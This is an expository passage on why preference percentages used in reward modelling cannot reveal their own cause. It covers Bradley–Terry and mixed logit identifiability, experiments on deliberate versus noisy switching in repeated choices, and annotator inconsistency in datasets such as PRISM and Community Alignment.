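Raising everyone's gap from 3 to 10 adds only one percentage point, because the pooled share cannot exceed the larger group's share of the population. When opposed preferences are strong, the pooled share mostly reflects how many people are on each side.

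Mixed logit also handles near-duplicate options better than Luce's rule does. In McFadden's example, people choosing between a pony and a bicycle are offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour and trim. Almost everyone who definitely prefers the pony to the first bicycle will also prefer it to the second. Similarly, if we add a reworded copy of B to the divided insurance group's options, A's share falls only from 59 to 56 percent. Luce's rule, applied directly to the pooled share, would reduce it to 42 percent.

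McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. This makes the model very useful for prediction, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence for any particular account of the people choosing. They say the distribution G can be interpreted as real differences in taste, or the whole formula as just a flexible approximation. For instance, a mixed logit could closely match the choices of Thurstone's single observer, even though the variation there comes from one person's fluctuating impressions and not from a population.

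McFadden had already raised this problem in 1976. He thought that economists might be on firmer psychological ground if they assumed random preferences within each person, and that a population might be a mixture of such people. Economists would then need to find out how much of the variance lay within individuals and how much between them. He also warned of "spurious contagion", in which stable differences between people look like the influence of one choice on the next. In the divided insurance group, someone who has chosen A once will choose it again with a probability of 92 percent, compared with 59 percent for a person drawn at random. The probability is higher because the first choice is evidence that the person already belonged to the larger group, not because it strengthened their preference for A.

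## Why can the percentage not reveal its own cause?

The Bradley–Terry formula in a reward model has no visible noise scale because engineers fix it at one. With r for an option's average utility, in a unit such as dollars, and s for the noise scale, the full formula is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))/s))

A preference probability of 60 percent means that the gap divided by the noise scale is 0.405. A gap of $100 with a noise scale of $247 fits, and so does a gap of $1,000 with a noise scale of $2,470. Both pairs give the same percentage, so even a million comparisons of A with B could not show which pair is right.

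Comparing more responses to the same prompt gives only the relative sizes of the gaps. If people also choose B over a third response, C, 69 percent of the time, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. The gaps could still be $20 and $10 or $2,000 and $1,000.

Preference percentages don't establish even the relative sizes of reward gaps across prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets the noise scale differ from prompt to prompt, since some tasks are less clear than others. Multiplying the rewards and the noise for one prompt by the same factor then leaves every probability unchanged. The difference in value between two insurance plans may be a hundred times the difference between two soup recipes when both preferences are 60 percent, but a model with a fixed noise scale assigns both a gap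 of 0.405. Determining the scale requires outside information, such as a difference whose size is already known.

### Fixed types and changing answers

The share also doesn't show whose answers would vary if the question were repeated. If a researcher draws people at random and asks each of them once, every answer has a 60 percent chance of being A, whether everyone wavers or 60 percent of people always choose A and the rest never do. The same is true of any other percentage. Variation between samples doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because in samples of a hundred, the number choosing A has a standard deviation of 4.9 in both.

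Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much remains unknown. They describe each pair of options with three numbers:

- A's lead is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B.
- Persistent disagreement is the variance between people's average answers, where A counts as +1 and B as −1.
- Hidden non-answers are the proportion of responses that conceal a tie, a refusal or a lack of opinion because the form requires a choice. The model assumes that people with no answer toss a fair coin.

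Anonymous forced choices determine the lead, which is 0.2 when A has 60 percent, but they only set limits on the other two numbers. Hidden non-answers can make up anything from none to 80 percent of the responses. Persistent disagreement can then lie anywhere between zero and 0.96 minus that proportion. All of these populations produce the same 60 percent:

| Population | Persistent disagreement | Hidden non-answers |
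|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 percent always choose A, 40 percent always choose B | 0.96 | 0% |
| 20 percent always choose A, 80 percent have no opinion and toss a coin | 0.16 | 80% |

The data have the same distribution in all three populations, so any statistical test, however sophisticated, gives each verdict equally often in all of them. A test that has to pick between two of the populations will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. It is also optimistic to assume that people with no opinion choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If they tend to pick the longer response, the share does not even give the correct lead. To tell the populations apart, researchers need other data, such as the same people's answers to repeated questions or answers collected with an option to abstain.

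### What more pairs can rule out

If the shares fit the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons are anonymous, even data on many pairs cannot show whether people change their answers or have fixed rankings. In Yellott's account of the model, each person draws new noise at every choice. Suppose instead that each person draws one noise value for each response and keeps it for every choice. Everyone then has a fixed ranking and never changes an answer, but the population shares stay the same for every pair. A reward model that fits its data perfectly is therefore no evidence that annotators change their answers.

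Shares that do not fit the model are more informative. Put 60 percent of people evenly on the three rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and spread the other 40 percent evenly over all six possible rankings. Two-thirds of the larger group prefer A to B, and so does half of the smaller group:

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6

The same sum gives 60 percent for B over C and 60 percent for C over A. In a group of fifteen, four people would hold each of the three cyclic rankings, and one person would hold each of the other three.

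No common scale can reproduce these shares, because A would have to be above B, B above C and C above A. Thurstone's general law can't reproduce them either, even with unequal dispersions and correlated impressions, because under normal noise the option with the higher average wins more than half the time. If we fit Bradley–Terry to equal numbers of each comparison, all three options get the same score. The result looks as if people found the options about equally good, although all fifteen may care a great deal about the order.

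The cycle rules out a single scale of this kind for everyone, but it does not show that people have different stable preferences. If everyone drew one of the fifteen rankings at random before each choice, the people would be identical and would often change their answers, but all three shares would still be 60 percent.

Differences between people and randomness in each person's choices can also combine to produce the same percentage. Suppose three equal groups hold the three cyclic rankings, and each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores. The shares are again 60 percent if people choose the better of two neighbouring options 89 percent of the time and choose their top option over their bottom one nearly 99 percent of the time.

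Other patterns also rule out fixed rankings. Under fixed rankings, the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A must total at least 100 percent and at most 200 percent. With up to five options, conditions of this form fully test whether pairwise shares could come from a mixture of rankings, as Stoye notes in *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2019). Suppose that 90 percent of people choose A over B and 90 percent choose B over C. If their answers reflect fixed rankings, at least 80 percent hold both preferences and must therefore prefer A to C, so a share of only 60 percent for A over C would be impossible.

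Si points out that one person could give these answers if A and C were unusually hard to compare. Si models this case by dividing the value gap by a difficulty that can differ from pair to pair. The table shows which explanations fit four sets of shares.

| A over B | B over C | C over A | One common scale | Different fixed rankings | One ranking, some pairs harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 31% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
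| 60% | 60% | 60% | No | Yes | No |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | No | No | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | No | No | No |

The last row needs both different preferences and differences in difficulty, or people whose own preferences run in circles.

Si also compares a mixture of fixed rankings with a population of noisy choosers who each have their own scale. With six or fewer options, the two can produce exactly the same sets of pairwise shares, but with seven there are exceptions. In one example, seven options are arranged in a row. Choices split almost evenly between options one or two places apart, but nearly always go the same way between options three or more places apart. One noisy person could produce this pattern, but no mixture of fixed rankings could.

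### Snacks and distorted images

In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si applies these tests to two existing experiments. The method assumes that participants are a random sample and that their tastes do not affect which pairs they see. It does not assume a particular noise curve or a fixed number of types.

In the first experiment, by Clithero, 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84 percent of the time, and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58 percent of the time. If a common scale explained these choices, KitKat should have beaten Fruit Snacks at least 84 percent of the time, but it did so only 61 percent of the time. Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, or about half the people may prefer chocolate and the rest prefer fruit.

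A common scale failed for 41.8 percent of the 680 possible sets of three snacks. Allowing some pairs to be harder to compare reduced the failures to 4 percent, and allowing people to have different preferences reduced them to zero. Assuming different preferences also worked better for sets of five snacks, even though it is more restrictive. It can accommodate 4.8 percent of randomly generated patterns for five options, compared with 11.7 percent for varying difficulty.

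The failure rates for a common scale partly reflect chance, because there were only 31 answers per pair. For example, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 votes to 13. If the population were evenly divided, a given option would still get 18 or more votes about a quarter of the time.

Better evidence of stable differences comes from another part of Clithero's experiment, in which the same 31 people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. For both Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 gave the same answer all ten times. Nine of them always put Fruit Snacks above the bar and M&M's below it, and six always did the reverse.

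In the second experiment, Prashnani and colleagues asked people which of two distorted images looked more like an original, and collected 40 answers for each of 4,800 pairs. A model with one common scale failed for about 30 percent of the sets of three images. A model that let only difficulty vary failed for 0.9 percent, and one that let preferences differ failed for 0.1 percent. Si suggests that people perceive similarity differently. But the public data do not show which answers came from the same person, so the shares could just as well come from identical people who draw a new ranking each time they answer.

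### Hidden annotator types

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that with only one two-way comparison per person, an AI developer cannot determine which kinds of annotators there are and how common each kind is, however many people take part. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) credits this result to "Qin et al." but cites the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues.

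The proof uses the mixed logit model, in which different people give different weights to a response's features. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every pair of responses splits fifty-fifty, whether the weights are large or small. We therefore cannot infer the size of the weights from the shares.

The same cancellation affects a 60 percent preference. Suppose responses differ only in length and can be short, medium or long. In one population, 60 percent of people like length and 40 percent dislike it, and each step in length changes the log odds of a person's choice by three. In another, 20 percent like length just as strongly, and 80 percent do not care about it and choose at random. Both populations choose long over medium 59 percent of the time and long over short 60 percent of the time. Their percentages would also match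 for any other pair of lengths.

A choice among all three lengths separates them. In the first population, nearly everyone wants one of the extremes, and only 5 percent choose the medium response. In the second, 28 percent choose it, because people who don't care about length pick each option a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that one choice among three or more options per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people. People only have to name their favourite, without ranking the others. The theorem requires that:

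- rewards are linear in known features, and choices follow the logit formula;
- very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it;
- the features vary continuously over a range that includes zero for every option;
- people's weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that two-way comparisons can reveal a person's weights if that person judges enough different pairs, so Raheja and Pochhi's claim that rankings of three or more responses are "necessary" for identification is too strong. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model would have a very large number of features. The calculation also uses the person's exact choice probability for each pair, which a single answer does not provide.

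Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between two or three phrases, and an algorithm sorted the users into hidden types and trained a language model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best models predicted preferences with 52 and 55 percent accuracy using two-way choices, and 58 percent for both using three-way choices. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65 to 63 percent. Models trained with knowledge of the users' true types reached 71 to 77 percent, so the three-way choices recovered only part of the missing information.

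The theorem also does not determine whether the weights belong to people or to occasions, since each person chooses only once. It applies only under the assumption of logit noise.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when people differ, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal even the average reward. For instance, if 60 percent of people have a log-odds gap of 5 in favour of A and 40 percent have a gap of 10 in favour of B, A wins almost 60 percent of comparisons, although the average gap favours B.

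### Choices and stated values

Economists have also asked people what an option is worth to them. In a typical experiment, people choose between a safe option and a risky one and also value the risky one, for example by stating the sure amount they would find equally good. The share who choose the safe option is often higher than the share whose valuations favour it. Many researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences or that one of the methods is biased.

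O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that stable preferences can produce this difference if one method is noisier. Suppose a lottery is worth $20 to someone who could have $21 for certain. If the noise in choices has a standard deviation of $4, this person will take the $21 about 60 percent of the time. If the noise in stated values has a standard deviation of $10, only 54 percent of the person's valuations will be below $21. The person then looks more cautious in choices, although the preference is the same in both tasks. With a sure amount of $19, the same person would look less cautious in choices, taking the $19 about 40 percent of the time, while 46 percent of the valuations would be below it.

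In the model, each person has one underlying value for the lottery, plus noise that is symmetric around zero but may differ between the two tasks. If people's values are also spread symmetrically around an average and are independent of the noise, the model predicts only that both shares will be on the same side of 50 percent. The shares then depend on the combined variation in taste and noise. If both are normally distributed, standard deviations of $8 for taste and $6 for noise combine to $10, the same total as identical tastes with a noise standard deviation of $10. A population with varied tastes therefore produces the same shares as one person with the average preference and more noise.

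O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this prediction on 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and stated values. In about 70 to 80 percent of the experiments, people looked more cautious in their choices. But only 20 percent of the older experiments and 12 percent of the newer ones differed significantly from what stable preferences allow.

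This result is weak evidence that preferences are stable, because the prediction allows half of all possible combinations of shares. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations and assumed normal distributions, they rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were the same in both tasks in about 80 percent of 84 groups of experiments. Neither task produced consistently more cautious preferences overall, but choices tended to be more cautious when the alternative to a sure amount was a lottery with two outcomes, and valuations when it had three. These rejections depend on the assumed distributions, so some may reflect noise that is not normal or not independent of taste, rather than a change in preferences.

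## Why does the same person give different answers to the same question?

When people in experiments choose repeatedly between the same two gambles, nearly everyone changes their answer at least once. Psychologists and economists disagree about whether these people have stable values and whether they switch by accident or on purpose.

### Four explanations

A person may have stable values but compare them imprecisely. The best-known account of this kind is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. In the version set out by Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, the person keeps a running total of evidence, X:

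X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(A) − u(B)) + ε(t)

At each moment t, the value gap, multiplied by a constant α, moves the running total of evidence towards the better option, while random noise, ε, with a variance of one, moves it either way. The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold b, and B when it reaches −b. If the steps are small, the log odds of choosing A are 2bα(u(A) − u(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale that depends on how much evidence the person waits for. If someone who chooses A 60 percent of the time doubles their threshold, they will choose it 69 percent of the time but take nearly four times as long. With the threshold fixed, a choice that splits 60 to 40 takes about a third longer than one that splits 90 to 10. The model therefore predicts that people are slow and inconsistent when the options are close in value. It also allows for occasional mistakes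 when one option is better in every respect.

Tastes may also change from one moment to the next. Someone offered either $5 or a coin toss for $10 might feel bold in the morning and cautious after lunch, and choose correctly for each mood. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call this preference noise, and call errors in comparing the options response noise. Preference noise never leads anyone to take $98 over $103, because people prefer more money in any mood. People sometimes choose such dominated options, but much less often than response noise alone would predict, so Bhatia and Loomes think a good model needs both kinds of noise.

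People can also switch answers deliberately. Suppose a person has two ways of valuing risk and cannot settle on one. By one standard, gamble A is worth $30 and gamble B is worth $60, and the other standard reverses the values. A cautious person who judges everything by its lowest value will value both gambles at $30. A coin toss between them is worth more than $30 by either standard, so this person prefers the coin toss to both. Without a coin, the person can get a similar effect by choosing A on some occasions and B on others. On this account, people may switch even when the same question is asked twice in a row, and some may pay for a coin toss.

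*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) proves that deliberate mixing also breaks a rule that all random utility models obey. The rule is that adding an option to a menu never makes people choose an existing option more often. But if people value options partly for how well they combine, a new option can make an old one more attractive.

Finally, people may have no preference until someone asks. Ghafouri and colleagues review two lines of research on this. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. These answers don't predict what people do or fit with their other opinions, and far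 fewer people give them when the survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Such a preference reflects something the person cares about, but a different wording or setting may bring other considerations to mind.

### Three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva tried to separate deliberate switching from noise by asking the same question repeatedly in a row. They gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten pairs of lotteries, each with up to four equally likely prizes. In one hard pair, the first lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. An easy pair offered 85 tokens for certain or a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96. In the remaining pairs, one lottery dominated the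 other.

Each pair of lotteries came up four times over 40 rounds, and the students did not know there would be repeats. On one of the four occasions they could pay a token (five cents) to let a simulated coin decide. Later they saw seven of the pairs three times in a row, and the experimenters told them about these repeats in advance. Only one randomly drawn decision from the two parts counted for payment, so the students had no reason to build up a varied collection of lotteries.

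Ninety percent of the students changed their answer at least once when the repeats of a question were spaced out, and 71 percent did when the repeats were consecutive. Nearly all the changes were on pairs that were hard to choose between. Twenty-nine percent of the students paid at least once to have a coin flip decide for them.

The 90 percent figure overstates how erratic the students were, because each had several chances to switch. On any one hard pair, between 39 and 51 percent of the students switched during the spaced repeats. If switching on one pair were unrelated to switching on another, 91 percent would switch on at least one of the four hard pairs. The same calculation for consecutive repeats gives 88 percent, but only 70 percent of the students switched on at least one. Some students probably switched often when the repeats were consecutive, and others hardly at all.

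Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that most of the switching was deliberate. When students faced the same hard pair of lotteries several times in a row, they took a median of seven seconds over the first choice and two seconds over each later one. They took about two seconds to click on an obvious answer too, so they were probably not weighing the lotteries again. In a questionnaire, 79 percent of those who had switched on consecutive repeats said they had done so on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify.

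Three short follow-up experiments each asked one question three times in a row. In one, with stakes ten times higher, half of the 26 students switched answers. In another, 34 percent of 47 students switched when choosing between payments on different dates. In the third, 42 percent of 57 students switched when choosing how to divide money between themselves and two others.

Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their conclusion depends on assuming that tastes stay fixed over the few seconds between consecutive repeats and that nobody gathers more evidence in that time. If people instead draw a new utility each time, a random utility model can explain the switching. The results for the costly coin depend less on this assumption, because in the standard random-preference model a person has a definite taste at the moment of choice and should take the better lottery rather than pay to flip a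 coin.

### Were the hard pairs just close calls?

Agranov and Ortoleva also argued that small differences in utility could not explain which pairs people switched on. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues dispute this in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025). The lotteries' average payoffs differed by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy pairs and by at most 7.25 in the hard pairs. Agranov and Ortoleva had picked the hard pairs because people in a pilot study were slow and divided over them, which is also how people behave when two options are close in value. Difficulty and closeness in value therefore almost coincided in their data, so a regression that included both could not separate their effects.

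Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran a new experiment with 103 students in Zurich. The students chose from each of 37 pairs of lotteries four times, at intervals. Thirty of the pairs were new and filled the gap between easy and hard choices. The researchers used another 20 pairs to estimate each student's attitude to risk. Students chose the same lottery all four times in 81 percent of cases, and they switched more often when the estimated utilities of the two lotteries were closer.

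The students then saw the 37 pairs again and chose an urn of four balls for each pair. All four balls could stand for one lottery, or the student could mix the two. Students chose a mixture 25 percent of the time. If they had switched between lotteries earlier because they wanted a mixture, a student who wanted three balls for A and one for B should have chosen A three times out of four. The proportions matched in only 15 percent of the 945 cases in which a student chose a mixture.

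An exact match is a demanding test, because the students had not known how many repeats to expect. But if they had chosen at random each time, using the proportions they later picked, about 41 percent of the cases would have matched. They would have chosen the same lottery all four times in about 25 percent of the cases, but they did so in 61 percent. Conversely, in half of the cases in which a student had switched, the student later chose an urn with only one kind of ball.

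The second experiment offered 225 online participants a free coin flip. When the experimenters halved all the prizes, and therefore the gaps between them, the share of coin flips on the hard pairs rose from 4.7 to 5.5 percent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take this as evidence that closeness makes people more willing to randomize. But people may also have cared less because less money was at stake. On the easy pairs from the original experiment, coin flips rose from 4.2 to 8.7 percent. That is well above the 4.7 percent for the hard pairs at full prizes, even though the gaps in the easy pairs were still larger after halving.

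In the third experiment, 221 people could have a coin flip that was either free or cost between 10 and 50 pence. They took the free flip 11.9 percent of the times it was offered and the paid one 4.5 percent of the time. Agranov and Ortoleva's 29 percent is a share of people rather than of offers. The matching figure here is 25 percent, since 56 of the 221 paid for a flip at least once, though they had 21 chances to do so, compared with ten in the original experiment.

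### What is still in dispute

Both sides agree that some people randomize on purpose when they have an obvious opportunity, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find the evidence for this from consecutive repeats convincing. They disagree about repeats that are spaced out and unannounced, where the evidence for noise is stronger. In the third experiment, 84 percent of those who noticed the repeats said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who had not tried, 12 described what amounted to a change of mind, and 10 mentioned hedging or something similar.

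Closeness cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Zurich students also chose between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103 tokens, and only four of the 103 students ever switched. A model that adds the same noise to every option's utility would predict much more switching. Changes in a person's attitude to risk can explain the result, since everyone prefers more money whatever their attitude to risk.

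Newer replications also find switching on consecutive repeats. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) tested 109 students in Rome with different lotteries. The switching rate was 34 percent on easy pairs and 38 percent on hard ones when the repeats were spaced, and 20 and 27 percent when they were consecutive. They attribute the switching to conflicts between prominent features, as when the lottery with the better chance of the top prize is also more likely to pay nothing. The difference in average payoffs did not predict switching in their first analysis. But once they included a measure of these conflicts, students switched less when the difference was larger, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues would expect.

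In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated the original experiment with 49 students and recorded their mouse movements. Eighty-four percent switched on spaced repeats and 65 percent on consecutive ones. On consecutive repeats, the mouse's path was curved for the first choice and much straighter afterwards, as if the students had planned all their answers at the start. On spaced repeats, the later paths were as curved as the first. Adamo and Coricelli interpret this as deliberate balancing across occasions, but evaluating the lotteries afresh each time could produce the same pattern.

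Other results from this experiment fit poorly with the deliberate account. Nearly a quarter of the students switched at least once on a pair with a dominated option, which is hard to explain as hedging. On hard pairs, switching on spaced repeats did not predict switching on consecutive ones. When Adamo and Coricelli fitted two simple models to the choices, the one with noise did slightly but not decisively better than the one with deliberate coin flips.

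When an annotator gives a different answer to the same pair of AI responses, noise, a change of mood or a newly constructed preference is a more likely explanation than deliberate switching. The evidence for deliberate switching is weakest under the conditions annotators usually work in, where a repeated pair normally appears without warning among other tasks and there is no lottery prize to hedge.

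### Inconsistent ratings of AI responses

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the ratings of AI responses in PRISM and also PluriHarms, a public dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were, also on a hundred-point scale. They used an automatic measure of similarity to find pairs of near-duplicates rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

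The PluriHarms rate partly reflects differences between the prompts. The similarity threshold was only 0.7, compared with 0.9 for PRISM, and all 673 observations came from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, one prompt was meaningfully more harmful than the other, so a 15-point gap between ratings could be reasonable. In the three pairs with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of observations and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5 percent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

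A 15-point change in a rating also doesn't necessarily change a preference. Someone who rates response A 90 and later 70 may still prefer it to one they rated 40.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator scored the same response to the same prompt from the same AI model twice. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to problems such as not reading the response, and one to a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One annotator scored an accurate answer about the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, at 89 on one occasion and 15 on the other. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

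All 44 cases were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so we don't know how often annotators score identical items inconsistently. These cases would be half of all repeats if the same annotators had rated 88 identical items twice, but only a tenth if they had rated 440.

The breakdown into types also depends heavily on the definitions. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. They found that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that definition. Some of the exchanges came from longer conversations, where the right score for the same words can depend on what was said before.

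When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more lenient rather than cancelling out.

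The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly every prompt above 90 has little room for a 15-point difference and will count as both harsh and consistent. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model. Screening out inconsistent annotators in advance would be hard, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

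### The same comparison three days later

The most direct way to measure inconsistency is to show people the same two answers again and count every result. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. An AI model had written one answer with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

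| Original answer | Same response preferred again | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One response slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| One response much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All comparisons | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Without ties, people who chose one response 80 percent of the time would agree with themselves at this overall rate. But participants could also answer "about the same", and did so in 18 percent of the main study's judgments. Moving from a slight preference to a tie counted as a disagreement, so some of the 24 disagreements may not have been reversals. With that many ties, people who answered at random would repeat an earlier preference only about 41 percent of the time.

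The sample is also very small. Even if we ignore that only ten people took part, the 95 percent confidence interval for overall agreement runs from about 57 to 77 percent. Random utility models predict that strong preferences will be more stable than slight ones. Strong preferences were more stable in this sample, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six if both kinds were equally stable.

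The comparisons were also atypical, because the researchers had used a language model to select, from 100 candidate pairs per participant, the 15 in which personal information made the most difference to the answer. Even so, when participants had called one response much better, they failed to choose it again about a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore could not expect their reward model to be very accurate. It predicted 72.8 percent of the strong preferences in the main study, close to the 73.9 percent that participants repeated themselves.

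### Errors that do not average out

Annotators make random errors, overrating a response on some occasions and underrating it on others. These errors usually pull the preference probability towards 50 percent without changing which response is ahead. With enough comparisons, a researcher can still detect a small lead.

Framing and order effects can push many people's answers in the same direction. Suppose that readers would choose A 60 percent of the time if position had no effect, but that showing a response first adds 0.5 to its log odds. They will choose A 71 percent of the time when it comes first and 48 percent of the time when it comes second. A company that always shows A second will conclude that B is slightly better, and collecting more comparisons will make the company more confident in that conclusion. If it shows each response first half the time, A's average share will be 59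 percent.

Wording effects are harder to correct. People choose differently when they read about a 90 percent survival rate than when they read about a 10 percent mortality rate, and neither version is neutral.

Repeating a question with the same wording and response order does not reveal these effects. An annotator who always favours the first response can have perfect retest agreement, and so can one who takes "helpful" to mean informative when other annotators take it to mean emotionally supportive.

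Even noise that is symmetric around a person's typical taste may not average out. Bhatia and Loomes give the example of someone choosing between $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $10, who values x dollars at x^α, where α is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. Anyone with an α below one should prefer the $5, so the average α of 0.9 makes this person slightly cautious.

If only the person's taste varied, they would take the gamble 40 percent of the time. If their taste stayed at 0.9 but they made errors in comparing the options, they would take it 43 percent of the time. With both, they take it slightly more than half the time. In a bold mood, the gamble seems much better than the $5, but in a cautious mood it seems only a little worse, so errors reverse more of the cautious choices than the bold ones. An experimenter who repeated the choice a thousand times and went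 by the majority would wrongly conclude that this person typically likes risk.

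## How much disagreement reflects stable differences between people?

If people differ in stable ways, a person's past choices should predict their later choices better than the population average does. Suppose half of a group chooses A 80 percent of the time and the other half chooses it 40 percent of the time, so A's overall share is 60 percent. Someone who knows only the overall share does best by always guessing A, which is right 60 percent of the time. Knowing which half each person belongs to raises that to 70 percent. If everyone chose A with probability 0.6, knowing a person's past choices would not improve the predictions.

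Real differences between people don't always improve the accuracy of predictions, though. If half of people choose A 70 percent of the time and the other half choose it 50 percent of the time, no guess does better than A for anyone, so knowing the person doesn't produce any more correct guesses. A test that scores the predicted probabilities would detect this difference.

Researchers often test the value of personal information by swapping a person's history for somebody else's and measuring how far accuracy falls. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* that this swap changes the topics as well as the person. They studied a language model that sorted news articles into categories with the help of a user's earlier articles. A random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, but a history built from other people's articles with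 the same categories and similar text lowered it by only 0.9 points. With the user's own history, the model was 2.3 points more accurate than one trained without any history. Sorting news is not the same as expressing a preference, but in both cases personal information should have to beat a model trained on everyone's pooled choices, not just a model with the wrong person's history.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

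In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant to hold six conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about something connected to their values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, saw up to four responses drawn from 21 models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

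People wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same responses. Kirk and colleagues found some clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within such clusters, but each person gave only one set of ratings, so we can't tell whether those differences would last.

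In the US sample, the most popular of four models would be a participant's first choice only 45 percent of the time, and the researchers conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. Identical people who waver could also produce this figure. Under Luce's rule, the most popular model would only need to be about 2.5 times as strong as each of the other three.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset makes differences between people easier to see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose the best of four responses. Annotators wrote some of the prompts themselves, and many annotators judged each of the others. To avoid four versions of the same answer, the researchers prompted one model to write several responses at once, representing diverse values.

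| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The shared prompts in Community Alignment show how a group splits over the same responses. But few people in Community Alignment or PRISM judge the same pair twice, so a split on one prompt could still come from individual inconsistency, which is considerable in PRISM. Researchers can instead test whether a person's choices on some prompts predict their choices on others. This test is more demanding because the preference has to carry over between topics. Someone may have firm views on both euthanasia and recipes without any pattern that connects them.

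A wide spread of individual scores is weaker evidence of stable differences between people than it looks. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, who each chose responses to 20 everyday prompts. The researchers scored the choices from 0 to 1 on two scales, traditional to secular values and concern with security to self-expression. People's averages varied widely in every country. But each person saw only about seven prompts per scale, if the prompts were evenly divided. If everyone had picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses, about half would still have averaged 0.14 or more from the midpoint.

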